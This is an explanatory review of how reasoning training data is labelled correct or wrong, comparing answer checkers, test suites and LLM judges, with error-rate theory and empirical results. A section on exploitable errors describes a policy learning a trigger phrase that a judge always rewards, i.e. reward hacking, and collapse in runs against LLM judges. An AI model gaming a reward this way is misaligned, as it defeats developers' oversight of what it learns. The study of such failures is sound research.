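# Ground-truth solutions or LLM judges for checking reasoning training data

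## How solutions in reasoning training data are labelled correct or wrong

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text. To make these models better at mathematics, programming and other multi-step work, developers train them further on worked solutions or reward them for producing correct ones. Good solutions written by people are scarce, so much of the training material comes from models, and a good deal of it is wrong. Developers therefore need to label each solution correct or wrong before using it in training. They can check it against an existing answer or set of tests, or use a second language model to judge it.

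A typical record in a reasoning dataset holds a problem, a reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before it answers) and a final answer. Many datasets also hold a reference answer, which the problem's source gives as correct. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label traces. An open-source program called Math-Verify compares the model's final answer with the reference answer, and that comparison alone determines whether the trace is accepted. The paper notes that the comparison does not establish that every step is valid.

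### Where the labels act

The simplest use of a label is to choose solutions for fine-tuning, in which a model trains to imitate example texts. In rejection sampling, developers sample many solutions to each problem and keep only those labelled correct. *LightReasoner* (2025) used a version with only one solution for each training problem in GSM8K, a set of roughly 7,500 school-level word problems. Between 4,000 and 7,000 problems were left after filtering, depending on the model.

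That filter also determines which problems the model trains on. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if a model solves a problem with probability q on each try, k independent tries yield at least one accepted trace with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. At q = 0.01 and k = 32, this probability is about 27%, so nearly three quarters of problems that hard drop out of the training set, even if the labels contain no errors.

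Developers can also label individual steps. To train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, they need to know where a solution first goes wrong, and an answer key does not show this. They can pay people to read the steps, infer the labels from the final answers that follow each step, or use a judge model. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, the judge's instructions are to find the earliest flawed step, count guesses, skipped steps and misused theorems as flaws, and mark the reasoning as flawed even if the final answer is right.

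In reinforcement learning the label becomes the reward. The model in training, or policy, writes several solutions to a problem, and each update makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the version in which a program confirms the answer. The reward function there is about as plain as one could ask for:

v(x, y) = α if the response y to the prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise,

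with α set to 10 after pilot runs. Training maximises the average of this reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. For GSM8K, the program takes the final number in the response and compares it with the answer key. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR popular, also took its rewards from rules.

The same verifier (anything that labels a solution right or wrong) often does more than one of these jobs. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, reports keeping only fine-tuning traces that passed the reward function already used for reinforcement learning. A systematic error in that function would affect both stages of training. The developers also favoured problems on which the retained traces agreed with one another, as some protection against lucky guesses.

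### What counts as ground truth

Ground truth means an independent standard of correctness. In mathematics this is usually a reference answer. In programming it is a test suite, which pairs inputs with the outputs a correct program should return. In formal mathematics it is a statement in a language such as Lean, for which a program can check any proposed proof. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists simulator scores and monitors for network constraints.

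Each of these methods confirms something slightly narrower than that the solution is correct. Tests cover only the inputs their author thought to include. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that Lean certifies a proof of the formal statement but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

A program called an answer checker compares each response with a reference answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, divides this process into stages: the checker extracts a piece of text from the response, normalises it, for example by removing spaces, and compares the result with the reference. It may compare the two as strings of characters, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions using symbolic mathematics software. One of the four checkers in Xin's audit tries all of these methods in turn.

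Trivial formatting details can decide whether an answer is marked correct. Both configurations of Math-Verify that Xin tested reject the fraction one half if a full stop follows it. A stricter script in the examples of *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) rejects "f(x) = 2x" when the model has put the formula in a box, the standard way to mark a final answer.

### Judges with and without the answer

An LLM judge is a language model that labels another model's output. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues systematically studied the use of LLM judges to evaluate chat assistants in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), mostly on open-ended questions without an answer key. Developers of reasoning models have since used LLM judges for mathematics and code, where an answer key may or may not exist.

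*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of judge. A reference-free judge, R(q, r), is given only the problem q and the response r, and must decide whether the response is correct. A reference-guided judge, R(q, gt, r), is also given the ground-truth answer gt, which usually makes its task much easier. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), for example, the judge only has to decide whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the ground-truth answer, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. When Yan and colleagues removed the ground-truth answer from the prompt, nearly every judge they tested became less accurate.

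The same project can check solutions both with and without an answer key. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a grader that receives the answer key and ignores the argument, so a solution with a wrong final answer is marked wrong even if its reasoning is good. It also describes a separate "key-blind" audit, which checks the reasoning without the answer key.

A reference-guided judge has more in common with an answer checker than with a reference-free judge. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that takes the problem, the response and the reference answer and returns 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference. Both a ten-line string comparison and a language model fit that definition. The paper's own verifier is a small language model that rechecks answers a rule-based checker has rejected, and it needs reference answers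 to do so. A reference-guided judge can still make mistakes. In the examples in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, OpenAI's o3 gave credit for partly correct sets. Even so, the most important distinction is whether the developers have an independent answer, not whether a program or a language model does the checking.

A reference answer in a judge's prompt is not necessarily ground truth. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could accept a wrong answer to an elementary problem that it solved correctly on its own. They reduced such failures by adding a reference answer to the prompt, but GPT-4 had generated that answer itself in a separate, earlier attempt. Such a reference guards against the influence of the text under review, but does not help with problems that GPT-4 gets wrong unaided, so a judge with only its own earlier answer to go by has no ground truth. An answer chosen by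 majority vote among the policy's own samples is not ground truth either.

### One problem, four solutions

Suppose that someone tosses two fair coins. What is the probability that they show the same face? The reference answer is 1/2.

Solution A lists the four equally likely outcomes, finds that two match, and answers 0.5. Solution B uses the same reasoning and writes 1/2. Solution C argues that the probability is 1/2 because the coins either match or they don't. The answer is right, but the argument is invalid, since it would also give a 1/2 chance of rolling a six. Solution D explains, fluently and at length, that the faces match in two of the three possible results (two heads, two tails, one of each), so the probability is 2/3. This is wrong because "one of each" can happen in two ways.

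| Solution | Strict string match | Symbolic answer checker | Reference-guided judge | Reference-free judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5, sound steps | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| B: 1/2, sound steps | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| C: 1/2, faulty steps | correct | correct | correct, if it compares only the answers | wrong if it detects the flaw, otherwise correct |
| D: 2/3, persuasive | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct if it accepts the argument, otherwise wrong |

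These are the labels one would expect from verifiers that work as intended, and a stray full stop could change some of them.

Solutions like C occur in practice. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) catalogues several kinds. In one, the model computes x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, so the final answer is still correct. In another, the model writes some confused steps and then gives the correct x = 1003 with no justification. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a solution that assumes three values of an unknown function without explanation and still reaches the right answer. A check of final answers passes all of these solutions, but a judge that reads the steps might catch the errors, which is an advantage of using judges, with or without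 a reference.

Reinforcement learning uses these labels as rewards. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes solutions with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Let A, B, C and D be the policy's four attempts, with a reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". Under the string match, the results are −1, +1, +1 and −1, so training penalises the sound solution A as much as the wrong solution D. Under the symbolic checker, A, B and C each get about +0.58 and D gets −1.73. If a reference-free judge catches the flaw in C but accepts the other three, C gets −1.73 and the others get about +0.58. If the judge accepts all four, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

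### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong solution labelled correct, and a false negative is a correct solution labelled wrong. The string match produces a false negative on A. The reference-free judge produces a false positive on D if it accepts the argument.

Solution C has a correct final answer but invalid reasoning, so whether accepting it is an error depends on what the developer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi write r* for the reward that the designer intends and r̃ for the reward that the verifier gives. The false positive rate is then P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0), the chance that a wrong solution earns the reward, and the false negative rate is P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1), the chance that a correct solution does not. Accepting C is a false positive if r* requires valid reasoning, but not if it requires only a correct final answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems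 with Language Models* (2022) already used "false positive" in the stricter sense, for right answers with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Two papers that define r* differently can therefore both correctly report very different false positive rates for the same checker.

Error rates with different denominators are also easy to confuse. The false negative rate above is a share of all correct solutions, whereas the 38.5% that Xu and colleagues report for one rule-based checker is the share of its rejected solutions that were correct. For fine-tuning, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong matters most, and it depends on how often the model was right. If a verifier with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% checks 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are correct, it accepts 90 correct solutions and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the resulting training set is wrong. If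 900 of the solutions had been correct, the wrong share would have been under 1%.

### Why the choice is a question of oversight

Oversight here means developers' ability to tell whether the solutions a model trains on or earns reward for are correct. Even a judge with a low error rate may not provide this, because the judge is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the model being trained.

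Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, where chance would give 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different companies and designs. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable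 models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of this link.

This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the judges in the grading experiment never read an argument. A judge that reads a trace line by line might catch mistakes it would have made itself. It might also miss mistakes it would not have made, as GPT-4 did when it accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. Either way, the results weaken the assumption that a second model, even one from another company, is an independent check.

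If the policy and a reference-free judge both treat the three results in Solution D as equally likely, the judge accepts the incorrect answer 2/3, the reward rises, and the training records show no sign of a problem. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Checking against the reference answer exposes the mistake, provided that answer didn't come from the models. Gupta and Joshi argue more generally that without an independent source, the errors it would expose become systematic.

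Ground truth also contains errors, since answer keys have misprints and test suites have gaps. But a misprint has a different cause from a model's misconception, so the two will rarely coincide, and developers can investigate a disagreement to find out which side is wrong. If the policy and its judge share a misconception, developers won't see a disagreement to investigate.

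## What theory says about errors in the labels

If developers know how often a verifier makes each kind of error, they can calculate how the errors will affect a filtered dataset and, under stronger assumptions, a policy in training. These calculations show why the same verifier can be adequate on easy problems and nearly useless on hard ones.

### Filtering

Suppose that a fraction b of the sampled solutions is correct. The verifier keeps a share 1 − FNR of the correct solutions, which is its true positive rate, and a share FPR of the wrong ones, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out the two probabilities involved. A random solution is both correct and accepted with probability b(1 − FNR), and it is accepted at all with probability b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the filtered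 set that is correct:

share correct = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rates come from experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The answer checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. The LLM verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If those rates held at every level of difficulty, the verifiers would classify 1,000 solutions as follows.

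| Correct among 1,000 | Checker keeps (all correct) | Judge keeps | Share of the judge's set that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 361 | 12% |
| 200 | 179 | 436 | 38% |
| 500 | 448 | 587 | 71% |
| 800 | 717 | 738 | 91% |

In the second row, the judge accepts 168 of the 200 correct solutions and 269 of the 800 wrong ones. "Correct" here probably refers only to final answers.

Filtering multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by (1 − FNR)/FPR, which is about 2.5 for this judge, whatever the odds were before. On the easier problems, the odds rise from 4:1 to 10:1, which gives a fairly clean dataset. On the harder ones, they rise from 1:4 to 2.5:4, so most of the dataset is still wrong. For the filtered set to be 95% correct at the same false negative rate, the judge's false positive rate could be almost 18% on the easier problems, but only about 1% on the harder ones.

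Judge labels are worst on hard problems, and an average can hide this. If half the solutions come from problems the model gets right 80% of the time and half from problems it gets right 20% of the time, 71% of the solutions the judge accepts are correct. Four fifths of the wrong solutions it accepts come from the hard problems.

In practice, error rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the model that wrote the solution. Gupta and Joshi report that one reference-free judge rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. Its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the solutions got stronger. At 83%, even if a judge accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.2. Stronger models also get more answers right, which partly offsets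 this.

A judge can also appear to recover hard problems that a checker loses. Suppose again that a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries and we draw 32 samples. The checker's false negatives lower the chance of keeping the problem from 27% to 25%. The judge would keep nearly all such problems, but on average it would accept 10.6 wrong solutions per problem and 0.27 correct ones, or about 40 wrong solutions for every correct one.

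Running the judge twice and keeping only the solutions it accepts both times would raise the factor from 2.5 to 6.2 if the two verdicts were independent, but they are not. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* models each solution as having its own chance of passing, so a wrong solution that passes once is more likely than the average wrong solution to pass the second time.

If the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, developers can raise the threshold for acceptance. This helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong solutions than of the correct ones. *ROC-N-Reroll* proves that the accuracy of rejection sampling on a given problem depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The part of the curve near zero false positives determines the highest accuracy that rejection sampling can reach, and Gupta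 and Joshi note that small-scale measurements do not predict that maximum.

### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, what counts is how much more reward correct solutions earn than wrong ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, and r* and r̃ again standing for the true reward and the verifier's, the two error rates give

E[r̃ | r*] = FPR + J r*, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

The expected reward is therefore a constant plus J times the true reward. J, known as Youden's index, is also the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong solutions more often. In the MATH-500 figures, the checker has a J of 0.90 and the judge 0.50.

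The constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If r̄* is the average true reward in the group, then

(FPR + J r*) − (FPR + J r̄*) = J(r* − r̄*).

Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are correct. The judge's expected reward is 0.838 for a correct solution and 0.336 for a wrong one, with a group average of about 0.46. Subtracting the average leaves about +0.38 for correct solutions and −0.13 for wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give +0.75 and −0.25, so the judge's values have the right signs but are about half as large. The same judge would let many wrong solutions into a filtered dataset. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales these values.

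Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when training repeats this update many times. They treat each problem as a slot machine with several arms. Each arm is a recurring way of attempting the problem, and training moves probability towards the arms that pay more than average. With one correct and one wrong approach, the probability w of the wrong one changes as

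dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything multiplying J on the right is positive apart from the minus sign, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong solutions die out. A lower J slows this down but does not change the end point. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.
- If J is zero, training has no systematic effect.
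- If J is below zero, wrong solutions take over.

This is the "rate, not fate" result. With any verifier, it fails if the policy never samples a correct solution, because there is then no correct solution to reinforce and w stays at 1.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each solution against its tests, then flipped results at random to set the error rates. Each group had eight solutions, each run lasted 1,410 updates, and they ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

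| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Training switches from improving the model to harming it at the point the theory predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability, while training with one that rejected 70% of correct solutions still produced a gain.

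The two runs at J = 0.3 are the most relevant to the choice between checkers and judges, because answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers and LLM judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. False positives do more harm in these runs, but the difference is about eight held-out problems on a single model, so its size is uncertain.

The theory's explanation for this difference is less settled than the result. Rad and colleagues attribute it to a rate law for late training, in which errors shrink as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. But that law predicts faster improvement with the verifier that had only false positives, and that verifier did worse. The law also describes a policy that is already nearly always right, whereas these policies solved about 15% of problems.

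The main equation works better when applied at the starting accuracy. There, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of solutions, so σ is small and J/σ is large. The verifier with only false positives accepts about 74%. According to the equation, learning is 2.3 times as fast with the first verifier as with the second. In groups of eight, many of which would contain no accepted solution, it is only about 1.25 times as fast.

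These two verifiers would differ much more as filters. If 200 of 1,000 solutions were correct, the verifier with only false negatives would keep 60 solutions, all correct. The one with only false positives would keep 760, of which 26% would be correct. J is a poor guide to which verifier to use for building a fine-tuning dataset, because it depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, while the share of kept solutions that are correct depends on their ratio.

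Extra computation may also not always make up for a low J. The runs in *Rate or Fate?* were too short to show whether noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap, using GSM8K and two smaller Qwen2.5 models with added false positives and false negatives. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more solutions sampled per problem.

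The theory predicts a lasting gap if developers penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model, as they often do. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. With a weaker reward signal, it settles closer to where it started, and longer training does not move it further.

Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. Rearranging the formula for the expected reward gives a corrected reward, (r̃ − FPR)/J, whose average equals the true reward. For the MATH-500 judge, an acceptance would count as about +1.32 and a rejection as −0.67, so correct solutions would average 1 and wrong ones 0. Cai and colleagues derive a correction of this kind, and a second one that needs only the false negative rate.

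The first correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Developers must apply it after GRPO has normalised the rewards, since normalisation would otherwise cancel it, and they need true labels to estimate the rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a small calibration set to estimate one pair of rates for all the data, and assumes that J is positive.

### Errors the policy can influence

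All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random. The error rates for correct and incorrect solutions then stay fixed during training, whatever the policy writes. The flipped test results in *Rate or Fate?* were random in this sense.

An error is systematic if it depends on features of the problem or the response, such as the answer's format or the presence of a keyword. The policy can learn to cause or avoid errors that depend on the response. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

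J describes the update at any given moment, but J measured before training does not predict where training will end. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Of the 800 wrong solutions, 40 contain a certain phrase, and the judge accepts all 40 and rejects the other 760. The false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.85, which looks excellent. But solutions with the phrase always get the reward, while correct solutions get it only 90% of the time, so the policy that maximizes reward uses the phrase every time. If the phrase spread to all wrong solutions and the correct ones stayed as they were, the false positive rate would be 100% and J would be −0.1.

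Whether the policy finds such a phrase depends largely on two things, according to Egashira and colleagues: how often the associated behaviour occurs at the start, and whether it goes along with good work. They measure the second with the conditional advantage,

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain the trigger t,

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the output. If a common trigger has a positive C, rewarding it also rewards some correct work. Performance improves until nearly every output gets the reward, and then stalls because the rewards no longer differ. If a common trigger has a negative C, training reinforces behaviour that displaces correct work, and performance can collapse. This has happened in training runs against LLM judges.

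A lower error rate can make training worse. In one arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true value. They then limited the error to one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that passed. Training went worse, especially for one of the two models, probably because the verifier's errors now biased the policy consistently toward overestimates or underestimates.

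Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them. A verifier that rejected every correct answer in English started with a J close to zero, but the models learned to avoid English and then improved at the arithmetic. If the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, though, the policy can't avoid the errors and learns nothing in that subject.

Some systematic errors depend on the problem, not on what the policy writes. If an answer key has a misprint, the checker rejects every correct solution to that problem, and J for the problem is zero or below. If the policy never produces the misprinted answer, J is near zero and the problem is merely wasted. If the policy often gives the same wrong answer as the key, J is clearly negative and training reinforces the mistake. Reference answers from a similar model are more likely to be wrong in this way.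 Gupta and Joshi conclude that problem-specific errors, which the policy cannot trigger, either erode accuracy gradually or do limited damage. They also point out that exploitable errors still lack a theory comparable to the one for random errors.

### How many true labels a judge can save

The formulas above take the error rates and the model's accuracy as known. Developers need true labels to estimate them, and it would help if a cheap judge could supply most of the information.

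The judge's labels are misleading on their own. The MATH-500 judge would mark 44% of answers correct for a model that is right 20% of the time, and 74% for a model that is right 80% of the time. The true gap of 60 points is again multiplied by J, which shrinks it to 30.

Developers can correct this bias with a method called prediction-powered inference. They average the judge's labels over a large sample, then use a small sample with true labels to measure how far the judge is off, and subtract the error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how many true labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores, then even with unlimited judge labels the true labels are worth at most

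1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number. They prove that no other unbiased method beats an optimally weighted version of this one. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is then at most 2. A thousand true labels plus any number of judge labels are worth no more than two thousand true labels.

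This is roughly because such a judge is wrong at least as often as the model fails. The correction requires counting the judge's mistakes, which then takes about as much work as counting the model's failures directly.

The factor is at most two and often much smaller. For the MATH-500 judge and a model that is right 80% of the time, ρ² is about 0.21 and the factor is 1.26, so about 790 true labels with the judge would be as useful as 1,000 without it. High agreement with the truth does not guarantee that a judge reduces the number of true labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of solutions at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time but provides no information about which solutions are correct.

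Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants. With yes-or-no judgements, it stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

The proof assumes that the true scores are binary, that the estimate is unbiased, and that developers choose the labelled examples at random. For judges that give probabilities, the proof covers only prediction-powered inference. Its most important assumption is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Judging can be much easier than solving, most obviously when the judge has the reference answer, but in that case someone has already obtained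 the true label.

Other methods use more information about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate of the model's accuracy. If developers know limits on those rates in advance, such a method may do better than the theorem allows, but the estimate depends on the limits being right.

The theorem applies to estimating a model's accuracy. It does not limit how much a policy can learn from a judge's rewards, and it does not mean that half the labels in a training set must be ground truth.

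## How accurate reference answers, tests and formal proofs are

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a ground-truth check without training a model, by running it on solutions whose correctness they have established another way. These measurements show that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs. A proof checker is hardly ever wrong about whether a proof is valid, but it cannot detect when someone has formalised the wrong problem.

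### How an answer checker compares answers

*Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a typical answer checker for MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers include fractions, roots, intervals and formulas.

The program first looks for the last boxed expression in the response. If there is none, it looks for a phrase such as "the final answer is". It does not fall back on the last number in the text, which might match the reference by accident. It then normalises both answers under two separate sets of rules and accepts a match under either set. The rules standardise fractions and roots and remove units, currency signs and the separators in long numbers.

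If the texts still differ, the program compares them as numbers, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. As a last resort, it uses symbolic mathematics software to check whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. This last check stops after five seconds because some model outputs take extremely long to simplify.

If the reference is 3/4 and the model answers 0.75, the program finds the match by comparing the numerical values. To match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1, it has to subtract one expression from the other. But if the reference is π/4 and the model answers 45°, the program removes the degree sign, compares 45 with about 0.785, and rejects a correct answer.

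### How often answer checkers are wrong

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured how often such rejections happen. The researchers drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people also labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, and their labels closely matched GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

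The researchers then ran three checkers on one strong reasoning model's responses. The table gives each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The 86% average that the paper highlights is for the verl checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can interpret LaTeX, the markup language in which models write formulas, and miss about half as many correct answers. All three have trouble with Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets.

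Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was about 99% or higher throughout, though it would be lower for a solver that is rarely right. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify had 99.5% precision and 93.5% recall, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.5% if half the responses were correct. At the same error rates, if a solver were right one time in twenty, about 9% of the answers Math-Verify accepted would be wrong.

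Recall fell as the solver got stronger. Math-Verify accepted 92% of correct answers from the study's two long-reasoning models, a lower share than from the weaker models. The researchers attribute this to complex problems that only strong models solve and whose answers the rules handle badly. For example, one reference answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote out the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Recall was much lower outside mathematics. On a dataset of general science questions, the three checkers accepted 35%, 58% and 47% of correct answers.

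### The same checker with different settings

A checker's verdicts depend on its settings as well as on which checker it is. Xin tested this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. Any rejection was therefore certainly a false negative, and no one had to label responses. For each checker, Xin counted only the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle.

The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify. One was set up for plain expressions and the other, the default, for LaTeX, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Spaces and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused 93% of the default configuration's failures. Without the about 2,000 synthetic reference answers, the range narrowed to between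 57.5% and 88.3%.

These percentages do not estimate how often a checker errs in practice, since models do not produce every rewriting equally often. That may also be why a string-based checker did best on Xin's rewritten answers, while the string-based checker in *From Accuracy to Robustness* did worst on real responses. To find a checker's error rate, a developer has to measure it with the settings and kind of responses the project will use.

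One of Xin's checkers also accepted some wrong answers because it compared numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which made it treat 10,001 as equal to 10,000. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, this checker rejected every wrong answer for references below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. The average of 16% does not show this threshold. The checker also returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewritten answers, usually because it couldn't parse them. It accepted all the others, so better parsing would have removed its false negatives in this test.

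Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction step alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for the same model on the same problems and answer key.

### When the reference is wrong

All these studies assume that the reference answer is correct, but it may be wrong. A checker can also reject a correct answer because the reference lists only one of several valid answers. Comparing answers with the reference more accurately would not fix either problem.

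Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separated the two causes. They started from a dataset of supposedly wrong answers to DeepScaleR problems, which other researchers had assembled from a model's rejected attempts. They found that 8 of a random sample of 20 were correct. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem and compared the rejected answers with these lists, first using Math-Verify and then using a GPT-5 judge to find equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed.

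Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset because of incomplete references or faulty comparisons. Incomplete references affected 9.0% of the dataset, which leaves roughly 7.4% for faulty comparisons, so incomplete references were at least as large a problem.

The total could be too high or too low. GPT-5 Pro could have listed some wrong answers as valid, which would inflate the total. The researchers would then have removed some answers that really were wrong, but this did not matter for their purpose, which was to obtain a dataset of only wrong answers. The pipeline may also have missed some correct answers, because if the true share was 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct answers only about one time in a hundred. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the final judge's decisions by hand and found no errors, but this check would not reveal valid answers missing from GPT-5 Pro's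 lists.

The 16.4% is a share of rejected answers, not a false negative rate. The same is true of the 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found for another checker.

References can be far less accurate than this. Zhu and Kang also examined BIRD, a dataset in which a model must turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. Human annotators wrote the reference queries. In a sample of 600 training examples, one author proposed corrections where needed and a second author checked them. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. BIRD is notorious for its errors, which earlier studies had already found in more than half of the dataset, so it isn't typical. Hard-to-write references are partly to blame, because questions in ordinary language are ambiguous and the right query depends on what the database contains. A mathematics problem with a single numerical answer leaves less room for ambiguity.

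Zhu and Kang regard comparison errors as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and annotation errors as the lasting bottleneck. To reduce comparison errors, developers can improve the rules or have a language model recheck rejected answers. But a reference-guided judge that correctly applies a wrong reference will still return a wrong verdict. To find wrong references, a person or model has to solve the problem again.

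### Why test suites accept wrong programs

A programming problem usually allows far more inputs than anyone could test, so a wrong program can pass if the tests miss the inputs it gets wrong. A program that gets one random input in a thousand wrong will pass 200 random tests about 82% of the time. Real mistakes often affect only unusual inputs, which random tests rarely include.

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that passed every test in the benchmark but gave different answers to the same input. The task is to repeatedly remove neighbouring pairs from a list of numbers so that the sum of the differences within the pairs is as large as possible. After each removal, the numbers on either side of the gap become neighbours. On the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program returned 159 and the other 167. The maximum is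 159, reached by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 (21 + 61 + 77). The second program used a shortcut that incorrectly tracked which numbers were neighbours.

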